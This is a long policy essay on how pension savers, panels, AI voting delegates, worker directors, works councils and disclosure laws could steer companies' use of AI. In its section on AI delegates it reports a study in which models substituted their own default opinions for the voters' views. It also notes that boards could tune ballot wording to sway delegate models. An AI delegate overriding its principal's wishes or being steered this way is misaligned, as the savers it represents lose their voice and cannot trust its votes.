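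The fund kept its promise by holding talks with 568 companies in 2019, up from 394 the year before, and voting more often at their meetings. In a separate question, whose result the fund had not promised to follow, 74.4% of members had also favored investing more in companies that scored well on such criteria. The fund did this with about €7.5 billion of shares. When it explained these changes to members in 2020, 77.1% of the 3,186 who answered supported the new investments, but only 56.5% supported the extra talks.

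So about 1,130 people had settled a policy for a fund with some 274,000 active members. Voters were older and better paid than the membership as a whole, but this probably didn't inflate support for sustainable investing, because older and better-paid people tended to be less enthusiastic about it. Low turnout is a more serious problem if people who cared about the subject were more likely to reply, and voters did lean slightly more towards green parties than the Dutch public did.

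In 2024 the fund added a panel much like the one Hart and colleagues propose. According to *Investor Democracy* (Bauer, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the organisers sent 20,000 random invitations and chose 53 of the 154 volunteers to match the membership. Forty-nine came to Utrecht for three days of briefings and discussion, and each received €360. Bauer and colleagues report that the share who wanted more sustainable investing rose from 23.8% to 62.8%, while the share with no opinion fell from 66.7% to 16.3%. Participants mostly became less attached to fixed rules, such as never owning a harmful company, and more interested in what an investment would achieve. They became no more willing to sacrifice returns. Only 43 people completed the final survey, so a few people's answers could shift the results by several percentage points.

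The board adopted some of the panel's 49 recommendations outright, including investment in Dutch social housing. It asked members to vote on a more expensive one, expanding impact investing, which here means lending to unlisted firms for projects with a social or environmental purpose. The fund invited 220,000 members to vote, told them that their pensions might suffer, and received 13,619 votes. Expansion got the most votes, with 41.5%, while 13.2% wanted to stop such investments. According to European Pensions' *Pensioenfonds Detailhandel to lift impact-investing allocation to €1.5bn*, the allocation will rise from about 1% of the portfolio to between 2% and 5%. Pensioenfonds Detailhandel's progress report, *Voortgang acties van de Deelnemersdialoog*, confirms that the fund has begun selecting investments.

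These results are good evidence that a fund can ask its members about their values and act on the answer. It is less clear whether a panel can represent the other members. On the panel, 85% supported expansion, twice the share in the full vote. The other members might have agreed after three days of study, or these particular experts may have been persuasive.

### Who writes the briefing?

A company would find it hard to bribe 150 anonymous panel members who serve for one year and have no political career to protect, but it could more easily influence what they read. The Dutch organisers took sensible precautions: panel members voted on which topics to hear about, outside academics helped find the speakers, and independent moderators ran the discussions. But the advisory group listed in Pensioenfonds Detailhandel's *Deelnemersdialoog* (2024) also included the fund's head of investments and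 two of its board members.

In the later vote, the researchers told a random 60% of voters that most people in an earlier group supported expansion. Some heard that this group was the panel, and others that it was simply fellow members. Hearing about the panel raised support by 7.5 percentage points, and hearing about fellow members had a similar effect. These briefings probably added four or five points to the winning side of a binding vote. The similar effects suggest that voters were following a majority and gave little extra weight to the panel's three days of study.

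AI would be a difficult subject for such a panel, because many people who understand the systems work for companies that sell them. Ordinary people can still discuss what they want from AI. In 2023 Meta gathered 1,545 people from four countries online to deliberate and vote on how generative AI should treat its users. An assembly of savers could decide how much profit it would give up to have claims handled fairly. It would need an independent test to learn whether the insurer's agents were handling claims fairly, and its guidelines could require the fund to demand one.

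### How an AI delegate would vote

AI delegates would represent every saver on every ballot. In the version that Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose, a language model first asks a saver about her background, her values and the issues likely to come up. For each proposal, it estimates the probability that she would vote yes. The fund then multiplies each saver's probability by her share of the money and adds up the results:

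support = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ

Here v is a saver's share of the fund and p is the estimated probability that she would vote yes. Suppose three savers own 50%, 30% and 20% of a small fund, and their probabilities are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Support is 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.04, or 61%. The fund could cast 61% of its votes in favor, or all of them.

Landemore co-wrote both this proposal and the one for investor assemblies. AI delegates avoid the assemblies' problem with volunteers and can handle unusual combinations of views, such as those of a saver who supports climate proposals except in the industry where she works. But delegates only add up separate opinions, so no saver changes her mind after hearing another's argument. Fulay and colleagues therefore suggest that delegates might work best alongside assemblies.

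The proposal includes a research plan but no results from real shareholders, so the evidence on accuracy comes from politics. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used language models to predict which of two policies from the programs of the presidential candidates Lula and Bolsonaro a Brazilian participant would prefer. The models beat a simple guess based on the participant's political orientation in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants chose among policies that included Lula's, every model was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the simple guess. The models included LLaMA-2, which is far weaker than today's models, so a current system would probably do better. Savers' views on shareholder proposals may be harder to predict, though, because many savers have never thought about them.

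### Millions of votes with the same error

Even if an AI delegate gets only 80% of savers' votes right, its errors might not matter. If it is as likely to mistake a yes for a no as the reverse, most of its mistakes cancel out across millions of savers, but they do real damage when they mostly favor one side.

Suppose 45% of savers, weighted by money, want the insurer to let AI agents reject claims without human review, and 55% oppose it.

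| Errors the delegates make | Accuracy | Predicted support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five savers on each side | 80% | 47% | Fails, as savers want |
| One in five opponents, no supporters | 89% | 56% | Passes, against savers' wishes |

The second set of delegates is more accurate but gets the result wrong. A fund that advertised only the delegates' accuracy would hide the most important figure.

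AI delegates' errors could easily lean one way if they tried to vote as savers would after careful study, which is one of the main attractions of the idea. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared instructing a model to predict how a person would vote with instructing it to judge which result would serve that person best. On contested political questions, the second instruction moved votes towards the model's own default opinion. Agreement with that default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

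The same instruction brought votes closer to expert opinion on subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination. A delegate might therefore help a saver judge whether a proposal would achieve its aim, but distort her view of whether the aim is worth the money. The experiment used 100 profiles of people invented by GPT-4o, so it measures how the models shift, not whether they represent anyone accurately. The models are now old, but the shift was more evident in the larger ones, so there is little reason to assume that progress will remove it.

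AI delegates can also be swayed by one-sided briefings. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) warns that official summaries of proposals tend to mention only their benefits, which could lead a model to vote yes every time. In company elections, the board writes most of the material that accompanies the ballot. If millions of delegates relied on that material, a board could test its wording on the same model until the model voted the way the board wanted.

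A fund could check for a lean by asking 1,000 random savers to vote for themselves and comparing their answers with their delegates' votes. An error as large as the 11 points in the second row would be obvious if the savers who replied resembled the rest. The test would not work for a delegate that is meant to predict what a saver would think after careful study, because the savers surveyed wouldn't have done that study. An assembly could help, since its members would have done some of it.

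### Whose system is it?

Asset managers already use AI in voting, mainly to form their own views. Fortune (2026) reported in January that JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, had cut ties with the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis and would rely on an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ. According to a company memo quoted by Banking Dive, JPMorgan is the first major investment firm to stop using outside proxy advisers for its American votes. Private Banker International reports that Proxy IQ analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. This suggests that people still make the decisions.

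This gives JPMorgan's savers no extra voice. Other shareholders might benefit if large managers stopped following the same two advisers and disagreed more often. But managers that build their systems on the same few AI models could vote alike again, and the reason would be harder to see than a published recommendation from ISS.

Savers' own delegates would also need a supplier. The fund manager is the obvious candidate, but it may want business from the companies whose directors are on the ballot. An AI developer could have a more direct conflict of interest. Alphabet and Anthropic both sell AI models and have public shareholders, so a delegate running on Gemini or Claude would sometimes vote on the directors of the company that trained the model. An independent supplier could let savers switch between models and publish how each one voted, but someone would have to pay for it.

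A saver can control a delegate without checking every vote, provided she can see what it did, correct it and replace it. The delegate could send her the three or four ballots a year on which it was least certain and learn from her answers. But people who never chose one of Vanguard's five policies are unlikely to answer these messages either. Fulay and colleagues worry that delegates would make savers even less engaged and, over time, less able to judge the issues.

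A fund could address this by ending a delegate's authority when the saver has not responded for two years, then applying an assembly's guidelines to that saver's shares. Without a limit like this, a woman who answered twenty questions in 2026 could still have her delegate voting for the insurer's directors in 2036, and the fund would count her as a participant even though she had seen none of their names.

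## Can workers on boards and works councils steer a company's use of AI?

An insurer's employees learn how it handles claims through their work, while a saver whose index fund owns a small stake in the company has little reason to find out. The employees see what management asks for and how a new AI system carries it out, and their own jobs may depend on the result. Codetermination gives them a legal right to act on what they know, either by electing some of the company's directors or by sharing in decisions about the workplace. Many European countries have some version of it. Germany's is the best known, and much of the evidence comes from there.

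### Worker directors and works councils in Germany

In German stock corporations, an executive board runs the business. A supervisory board appoints and can dismiss the executives, sets their pay, and takes part in big decisions such as large investments or outsourcing. According to Jäger and Schoefer's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026), workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees. In companies with more than 2,000, they elect half, but the chair, who generally represents the shareholders, can break a tie. Only large coal, steel and mining companies have full parity between workers and shareholders, under a 1951 law.

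Most worker directors are ordinary employees elected by their colleagues, though unions can nominate some outsiders at larger companies. Worker directors have the same powers and fiduciary duty as other directors, and they owe that duty to the company rather than to the people who voted for them.

A works council is a separate body that employees elect at their own workplace. It has the right to be informed, to advise and, on some matters, to refuse consent. Workers can set one up wherever at least five people are employed, but they don't have to, and only about 40% of German workers have one. The employer needs the council's agreement on working hours, leave schedules and the monitoring of staff. If they can't agree on one of these matters, a conciliation committee decides, with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair.

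Suppose the insurer in the flooded-kitchen case is a German stock corporation with 3,000 employees. Its staff would elect six of the twelve supervisory directors, who could ask why the executives had told the claims agents to lower the average payout. Its works council could negotiate over software that records how fast each claims handler closes a file. The woman with the flooded kitchen could not vote for either body. She would benefit only if helping her happened to serve the employees' interests or they thought it was right.

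### What worker directors changed

Companies with worker directors pay more, but not necessarily because of those directors. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) followed Norwegian workers between 2004 and 2014. Those who moved to a company with worker directors earned about 4% more than former colleagues who moved to a company without them. Their wages also fell less when the company's value added (revenue minus the cost of materials) fell. When value added fell by 10%, wages fell by 0.2% at companies with worker directors and by 0.9% at companies without them.

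Norwegian employees can demand board seats once a company has more than 30 staff, so if worker directors raised pay, it should jump at that size. Pay didn't jump there, and it didn't rise in the years after a company added worker directors either. Companies with worker directors do pay more, but the researchers explain in a VoxEU column that this is entirely because those companies tend to be larger and more unionised.

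A 1994 reform in Germany created something close to an experiment on worker directors. Until then, nearly all stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, even if they had only 50 employees. The reform ended this duty for companies with fewer than 500 employees, but only if they were incorporated after August 10, 1994. Older companies had to keep their worker directors permanently, so two similar businesses, one incorporated that July and the other that September, could have different boards for decades.

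Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared stock corporations incorporated up to two years before the cutoff with those incorporated up to two years after it. They also checked the results against limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. Their estimates of the pay gain at companies with worker directors ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, and their main comparison rules out a gain of more than 4%. Workers didn't receive a larger share of what the company produced, and pay within the company was no more equal.

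The findings on investment are a better guide to how such a board might treat AI. The German companies with worker directors had, if anything, more capital per worker than companies without them, and they produced 2% to 8% more value per worker. This contradicts the 1979 prediction by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling that workers who gained control would consume a company's assets until nobody wanted to lend it money. An earlier version of the study, in which Jäger and colleagues used a larger set of company accounts, put the stock of long-term capital 40% to 50% higher at companies with worker directors. It also found that these companies outsourced less. Companies without worker directors produced 43% of their sales in-house, and the share was about 16 percentage points higher at companies with them. The revised study concentrates on wages and uses different records, so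 the outsourcing result is less certain than the result on pay.

If worker directors treat AI as they treated machinery, they will seldom oppose it. Berthold Huber, a worker representative at Siemens, described their aim as "the long-term safeguarding of the company through investments and innovations". Worker directors at the insurer might well support AI tools that its own claims staff would run, and resist a contract that outsourced the whole department. That could help customers if experienced handlers monitor the system. But the machinery of the 1990s and 2000s mostly needed people to operate it, and the German companies with worker directors employed, if anything, slightly more people, and more of them were skilled. Worker directors have less reason to welcome an investment that replaces the people who elected them.

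Finland introduced a right to worker representation in 1991 for companies with at least 150 employees. *Voice at work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) examines this reform and later Finnish changes. It mainly compares companies that had 150 to 250 employees before the law with companies that had 50 to 149. Wages rose slightly at the companies the law covered, productivity rose rather more, and investment and survival rates did not fall. Finnish companies negotiate the form of representation with their workers and usually agree on a softer form than Germany's, built around sharing information. Jäger and Schoefer think this softer design may explain the gains in productivity. They also cite a study of large French companies, which had to add worker directors in 2015, that found similarly modest effects even though French unions and employers get on much worse.

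### Why a minority of seats changes so little

Shareholders could outvote the workers in nearly all of these cases. Jäger and colleagues draw on a theory of authority within organisations to argue that a minority gets its way mainly on matters the majority doesn't care about. Shareholders care about wages, and they will usually care about AI too, at least when it promises to cut costs. Workers with a third of the seats may therefore have the least influence over the decisions that involve the most money.

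German coal and steel companies offer a rough test of full parity on boards, which their workers have had since 1951. An older study by the economist Jan Svejnar found that wages there rose about 6% relative to other industries. The 1994 comparison rules out a rise that large for a one-third share. But Svejnar's study relied on industry averages, so the rise may partly reflect other changes in German coal and steel after the war.

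The small effects could also have other explanations. Industry-wide agreements cover about half of German workers and leave less for a company's own directors to change. Many European managers also consult their staff informally, so the first worker director may add little new information. Most supervisory board votes are unanimous, which could mean that worker directors won changes before the vote or that they gave up because they knew they would lose.

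The evidence is thinnest for the companies that direct the most AI. Fewer than a tenth of the companies in the 1994 comparison ever grew past 500 employees, and none of these studies measured how a board used AI. The studies make it unlikely that giving workers one third of the board seats would transform a company, but they are weaker evidence about giving workers half the seats at a company with 50,000 employees.

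### What works councils can do about AI

A works council has more control than worker directors over any one AI system, because the employer often needs the council's consent. The council's right to consent comes from a rule about technology that can monitor employees' conduct or performance. According to *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a guide by the regional textile employers' association Südwesttextil, the rule covers every AI system that makes monitoring even theoretically possible. That includes most workplace AI, since nearly all of it records what each user types. The guide also mentions a Hamburg labor court ruling that the works council had no such right when employees used ChatGPT through private accounts in a browser.

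Deutsche Telekom's works council has used these rights to negotiate a series of agreements on digital technology since 2016 that go beyond individual products. They require management to consult the council before buying new systems, describe its digital plans for the next two years, and use AI in ways that improve working conditions and protect privacy. Early notice matters because once a company has signed a contract with a supplier, the works council can argue only about the system's settings.

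The OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries, tested whether such talks could help both sides. For *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Anna Milanez ran a laboratory experiment in which workers at three German manufacturing companies used a simulated algorithmic management system, meaning software that does some of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks. The researchers varied the system's design in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council members then discussed the options and agreed on a design that, in their judgment, kept the productivity gains and made the work better.

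This evidence is encouraging but limited. The participants were judging a simulation, so nobody had to meet a sales target or lose a job, and Milanez calls for larger studies in more industries and countries. German manufacturers with works councils are also used to such discussions. The experiment supports the claim that consultation can improve a system's design once a company has decided to keep its workers, but the participants weren't asked to agree on whether to keep them.

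*Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher*, an October 2026 press release from the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, makes the broader claim that companies with codetermination do better at digitalisation. The foundation belongs to the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB), so it has a stake in the result. The Norwegian study is a reason for caution about the comparison, since large companies are more likely to have worker directors and can spend more on technology. At most, the finding is evidence against the fear that worker representation stops companies from modernising.

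The BDA, the main confederation of German employers, has objected that a software update can lead to months of talks with the works council, and then to conciliation. The objection is stronger for AI, because a supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year. The company would fall behind if it had to negotiate every replacement, but without any new talks, the works council's approval would be for a system that is no longer in use. An agreement could avoid this by setting limits on what the software does, such as how many tasks it may assign per hour, whichever model is running.

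Unions want to extend the rights instead. The DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) calls for new, clear rules on codetermination over AI. In September the metalworkers' union IG Metall rejected employers' proposals to restrict works councils, according to dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026). In December the DGB and the employers' confederation BDA agreed on AI's opportunities for the economy but not on the role of codetermination, as *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports. A government that wanted to change the law in either direction would face opposition from one of them.

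Even works councils with strong rights can lack the knowledge to use them. A 2021 law lets German works councils bring in an expert at the employer's expense when they have to assess AI. The OECD finds that worker representatives welcome the law but consider it insufficient, partly because it helps only workplaces that already have a works council. It also lists a lack of AI expertise among the main difficulties for both unions and employers. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* suggests checklists, codetermination plans and a moderated discussion of what a system should do before anyone specifies it. It separates tools that assist an employee from tools that take over a decision. This distinction is sensible because a checklist for a spelling aid would be inadequate for a system that rejects claims. Ernesto Klengel, who directs the foundation's institute for labor law,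 argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that works councils do their best but that standards extending beyond individual companies will be indispensable.

The European Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act would include a chapter on algorithmic management. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) report in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that, at the end of November 2026, the commissioner in charge, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December. The European Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a text after that. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, adopted an opinion on the same subject in March.

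Aloisi and De Stefano, labor lawyers, argue that existing EU law leaves gaps. One directive protects people who work through platforms such as delivery apps, but not ordinary employees. The AI Act covers only some systems, and a scheduling tool can comply with every privacy rule while setting targets that nobody can meet. In an October EU survey of small and medium-sized companies, 42% already used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their uses. The two lawyers want employers to assess the risks before they install a system, offer independent human review and suspend systems that do harm. They also want unions to bargain over the design, because workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed can't change much.

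All of these rights protect people at work. Under the rule on monitoring, the works council must consent if the insurer's claims agent works alongside 500 handlers, because the agent records which of them overrule it. If the agent replaces all 500, there is nobody left to monitor, and it may no longer need consent. The works council could still demand talks over mass job cuts and obtain compensation for the people who leave, but it couldn't forbid the cuts. If the insurer stopped hiring and waited for people to retire, it might not even have to hold those talks.

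### Giving workers a veto

The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras thinks German parity falls short because the shareholders' chair casts the deciding vote. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, Ferreras (2025) proposes that AI companies add a second chamber, elected by employees, alongside the shareholders' board. The two chambers would jointly choose the top managers, and each could veto major strategic decisions. She compares a company governed only by shareholders to a Britain with a House of Lords but no House of Commons.

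She argues that AI changes quickly and that the people building it learn about its dangers long before any official does. Regulators may ban harmless things if they act early, or end up relying on the companies for advice if they wait. Whistleblower laws help only a little, because a company can offer departing staff generous payments with confidentiality agreements attached. A chamber of employees would bring their knowledge into the decision. If a company's researchers believed a model would help attackers break into hospital networks, they could block its release under her plan without leaking anything or finding a sympathetic trustee.

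Ferreras writes that managers' only stated fiduciary duty is to maximize shareholder value, but this was already untrue of public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. Her complaint about who holds power still applies, because Anthropic's employees had no vote for a majority of the board.

The staff revolt that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI is more awkward for her. Employees there already had something close to a veto, and an elected chamber would probably have voted the same way. An employee veto would slow a reckless release only at companies where employees are more cautious than management, and stock grants make that less likely. Barring employees with large holdings from the vote would help, but at a leading AI company that might exclude most of the senior researchers.

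American proposals have stayed closer to the German model. Jäger and colleagues describe two federal bills from 2018. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act would have let employees elect 40% of the directors of large companies, and the Reward Work Act a third. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed 45% in his 2019 presidential campaign, and his staff on the Senate labor committee returned to the idea in an October 2025 report on AI and jobs. All of these shares are below half. Judging by Germany and Norway, such directors would have little effect on pay, and Blandhol and colleagues conclude that workers would probably not gain from a law requiring them. But unlike European companies, American ones have few works councils or industry-wide agreements, so a worker director might be the first person in the boardroom to describe how an AI system behaves in daily use.

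Warren and Sanders did not use headcount, as Germany does, to decide which companies the law would cover. Warren's bill applied to companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, and Sanders's plan applied to all listed companies and to others with at least $100 million in revenue or assets. They did not choose these tests with automation in mind, but a company that needed fewer people could remain covered under them even if it fell below a headcount threshold.

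### A company that outgrows its workers

Suppose the German insurer shrinks from 3,000 employees to 400 over ten years while its AI agents take on more business. The table applies current German law and assumes one workplace and a twelve-member supervisory board.

| | Start | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 3,000 | 1,500 | 400 |
| Yearly revenue | €900 million | €1.2 billion | €1.6 billion |
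| Revenue per employee | €300,000 | €800,000 | €4 million |
| Directors elected by workers | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 | None |
| Works council members | 21 | 15 | 9 |
| Council members released from other work | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Workers lose parity by the fifth year and every seat by the tenth, although the insurer has more customers and more revenue than ever. This can happen without anyone repealing a law or breaking a promise, because the law counts the people a company normally employs, a count that excludes AI agents. Staff at an outside supplier count towards the supplier's total, and staff abroad generally don't count.

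The works council still exists, because a company needs only five employees to have one. But it has nine members, down from 21, and only one can work on council business full time. She would have to keep up with AI systems that now run nearly the entire company. Most of the employees who could tell her how the claims agents treat people are gone.

German companies are not yet shrinking like this. Most of those that use AI report no effect on jobs, and about a third report a slight decrease. Germany could therefore change the thresholds now, while the worker directors who would benefit are still in office and can ask for the change, rather than in ten years, when the insurer would have none left.

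The 1994 reform suggests a possible fix, because it kept worker directors in older companies and didn't let those companies avoid the requirement by reincorporating. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the arrangement after shareholders challenged it. If the insurer had been incorporated in 1990 and didn't belong to a single family, it would keep a third of its board seats for workers even with 400 employees. Lawmakers could extend this principle by requiring any company that once had parity to keep it, however few people it later employs.

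That would protect seats at companies that used to be large employers, but it wouldn't create any at an AI-run insurer founded in 2027 that never employs more than 60 people. It would also give each remaining employee more power. If a workforce that elects six directors shrinks from 3,000 to 400, it goes from one director for every 500 workers to one for every 67. If the older insurer ended up with 40 well-paid engineers who supervise the agents, they would elect half the board. Their interests might be closer to the shareholders' than to those of the claims handlers who held the seats before.

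### Thresholds that AI can't shrink

A revenue threshold would cover the new insurer as soon as it became large. Under Warren's $1 billion test, the shrinking insurer would remain covered as its sales grew. But revenue is a crude measure of importance. A fuel wholesaler with thin margins can have enormous sales and few decisions to make, while an AI laboratory may have little revenue in the years when its choices matter most. Sanders's alternative asset test would cover some of these laboratories. Owners could also split a company into smaller ones to avoid the threshold, so the law would have to add up the revenue of companies under common control, as German law already does with employees.

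A threshold based on computing would target AI more directly. For example, the law could count every €80,000 of annual spending on AI as one employee. If the insurer spent €136 million a year on its agents, they would count as 1,700 employees. Together with its 400 human employees, that would make 2,100, enough to give workers half the board seats. But the price of a given amount of AI work tends to fall quickly. If it halved, the same agents would count as 850 employees, and the new total of 1,250 would give workers only a third of the seats. After five halvings, the total would be about 450 and workers would lose their seats, even though the agents were doing the same work. Counting computation instead of spending would help only for a while, because newer models often need less computation for the same task.

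Counting decisions might be better in some industries. An insurer knows how many claims it settles each year, and a bank knows how many loans it refuses. A regulator could set a threshold at, say, 100,000 decisions a year about individual people, whether staff or software made them. A company that designs engines or trains models has no such unit, so a general law would probably still use revenue and assets.

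### Avoiding worker directors by choosing a company form

Better thresholds wouldn't help if companies could opt out. Jäger and Schoefer find no cluster of companies just below the sizes at which worker directors become compulsory, which suggests that owners don't mind worker directors enough to stop hiring. But Sick (2026) writes in *Mitbestimmung zukünftig sichern* that more and more companies avoid or ignore worker representation on their supervisory boards. Both can be true, because a company that can change its legal form doesn't need to limit hiring to avoid worker directors.

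Sick, who writes for the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, sees the European company (SE), a legal form open to businesses in any EU country, as the main problem. Managers setting up an SE negotiate worker representation with the employees. If the talks fail, workers broadly keep the share of board seats they had before. A German company with 1,900 employees can therefore become an SE with worker directors in a third of its seats, grow to 20,000 employees, and never have to give workers half the seats. A company that converts with 450 employees may never have any worker directors.

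The same freeze would help workers at a company that shrinks. If the insurer became an SE while it had 3,000 employees, its workers could keep their half of the board even when only 400 were left, unless their agreement provided otherwise. But managers choose when to convert. A company that expects to hire has a reason to convert early, while one that expects to replace its staff with AI can keep its German legal form until its workforce is too small to require worker seats on the board.

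The planned EU Inc. could widen the gap. It would be an optional company form meant to help businesses, especially start-ups, operate and raise money across the EU. Sick compares it to another barn door opening, and the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung calls it a massive threat to codetermination. Its supporters can fairly reply that start-ups have far fewer than 500 employees and struggle with 27 sets of company law. The first point is weaker now that a start-up can succeed without becoming a large employer. Much depends on the final rules, especially whether an EU Inc. that does most of its business in Germany can follow the law of a country without worker directors. If it can, a revenue threshold in German law might apply mainly to older companies.

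### Who should elect the directors if few people work there?

A revenue threshold could give people other than shareholders six seats on the insurer's board, but it would not settle who should elect them. The 400 remaining employees are the simplest choice, though the insurer's decisions affect many more people.

The insurer's 2,600 former employees know the business and have lost the most. They could elect directors for, say, ten years after they leave. But their main interest in the company would be their pensions and any remaining compensation, and a fund that pays pensions out of the insurer's profits gains when the insurer pays out less in claims. Their knowledge of its systems would also be out of date within a year or two, and unlike employees they could not strike.

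A director elected by all policyholders might back the practice that left the woman without a kitchen, even though policyholders seem closer to the people the insurer is supposed to serve. In any given year, most policyholders pay premiums and make no claim. If the agents reject valid claims and premiums fall by €20, that majority is better off until they need to claim. Few policyholders would vote, either. Turnout was 6.7% in the Dutch pension fund's first ballot, even though the result was binding. Drawing a panel of policyholders by lot and letting it choose the directors would help with turnout. It might also help with the conflict between the majority and people with claims, if the panel heard from people whose claims were rejected.

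Letting residents elect a director makes sense when a company's effects are local. People near a data center live with its noise and its demand for power and water, and they could elect someone who raises these problems on the board. If an insurer has customers all over Germany, residents of the head office's town would mostly defend the jobs that remain there. The public is too large to elect a director of every insurer, so in practice a ministry or a parliament would appoint one, who would represent whoever won the last election.

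These directors would be subject to the same law as today's worker directors, so they would owe their duty to the company, and confidentiality rules would stop them from telling their voters most of what they learned. They would need more than half the seats or a veto to keep shareholders from outvoting them. Giving policyholders a third of the board would probably do little to improve how insurers handle claims, since the same share gave workers no measurable rise in wages.

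The law might do more if it gave policyholders' directors the narrower power to order an outside test of the claims agents, and to stop the agents from rejecting any claim without human review until the results arrived. Shareholders could not outvote that order, and the power would not depend on the number of employees. The directors would still need testers who could tell fair rejections from unfair ones among several million, and few of the people who used to make those judgments would still work at an insurer with 400 staff.

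## What does compulsory disclosure of AI's effects change?

Impact disclosure is a required report on how an institution's activities, including its use of AI, affect people. A law could help the woman with the flooded kitchen by making her insurer publish how its AI agents treat claims, without giving anyone a seat on the insurer's board. Legislators like disclosure because it costs the state little and leaves managers free to run the business. By December 2026 the European Union and several American states had passed such rules, bills were pending in Congress, and six AI companies had promised to hire outside auditors.

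### How a report could help her

Suppose every home insurer had to publish the share of flood claims that its AI agents reject, and the share of those rejections that a person later reverses. Each insurer would have to record both figures, which it might otherwise have chosen not to do. It would also have to count claims the same way as its rivals, so that it couldn't leave out a rejection by listing it as "withdrawn by customer". The figures would also have to be public, so that people other than the regulator could see them.

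For disclosure to change anything, readers would have to understand the figures and have some way to act on them. A reversal rate of 12% is hard to judge until a journalist or a price-comparison site sets it beside a competitor's 3%. A policyholder could then switch insurers when her policy ended, her lawyer could use the figure in court, and a regulator could open an investigation. A researcher with no policy to cancel and no standing to sue could only write about the figure.

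Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared many transparency laws in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and found that they work best when the information fits into decisions people already make and companies notice the result. Managers may also improve a figure before anyone reads it, because they have to sign it and expect questions.

### The main rules in December 2026

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | If the report is missing or false |
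|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 (not yet in force) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Whom a high-risk AI system could harm, and how people will oversee it | National regulator | Each member state sets the penalty |
| EU sustainability reporting | Companies with over 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover | Important effects on workers, customers and the environment | The public | Each member state sets the penalty |
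| New York layoff notice | Employers planning large layoffs | Whether automation contributed | State labor department | Unclear for the automation question |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (a bill) | Listed companies and federal agencies | Jobs cut, created or left unfilled because of AI | US Labor Department | Knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime |
| White House accord | Outside auditors of six AI companies | Whether safety controls work | A committee of the company's board | No legal penalty under the accord |

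Article 27 requires an organisation to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses certain high-risk AI systems. The organisation describes how it will use the system, which groups the system could harm, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. It then sends the regulator a completed template. Public bodies must also enter a summary in an EU database, but private companies don't have to publish anything.

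The Article 27 duty to carry out an assessment was due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed the part of the Act that contains it. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the new date for this class of systems as December 2, 2027. Even then, the only insurers the duty will cover are those that use AI to assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance, so a company whose agents reject flood claims will not have to carry one out. The penalty depends on the country because the Act's own list of fines for organisations that use AI, as passed in 2024, leaves out Article 27.

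Kandasamy (2026) objects in *The Human Utility Factor* that the AI Act applies to one system at a time, so a company can comply with every rule while AI eliminates thousands of its jobs. That is true, but wrongful refusals have to be assessed in a particular system, and lost jobs need to be counted in a different report.

The EU's sustainability rules come closer to such a report, because they cover a company's effects on its whole workforce and on its customers. The rules adopted in 2022 were due to cover about 50,000 companies, but a simplification agreed in December 2025 exempted the large majority by limiting the rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Each company decides which effects are important enough to report, and an outside auditor gives only limited assurance, checking for signs of error without the full testing of a financial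 audit.

The employee test has the same problem as the headcount thresholds for worker directors. The shrinking German insurer would no longer have to report once it fell to 1,000 employees, even though its revenue would still be growing. Customers would lose the report during the years when AI agents took over most decisions about them.

### Safer mines and narrower pay gaps

The evidence that disclosure can change conduct, some of it quite strong, comes from subjects older than AI. Since 2010, American law has required mine owners that file with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already public on a government website, so Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) could isolate the effect of also publishing them in financial reports. They compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners don't, before and after the law.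 Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% at the mines covered by the law, relative to the others. Output per worker also fell slightly, so the improvement probably wasn't just better paperwork.

The safety records were already public, but investors now received them in a document they read. Share prices and fund holdings responded to the disclosures, which suggests that mine managers were reacting to shareholders. The records came from government inspectors, an advantage that an AI company's report on its own systems would usually lack.

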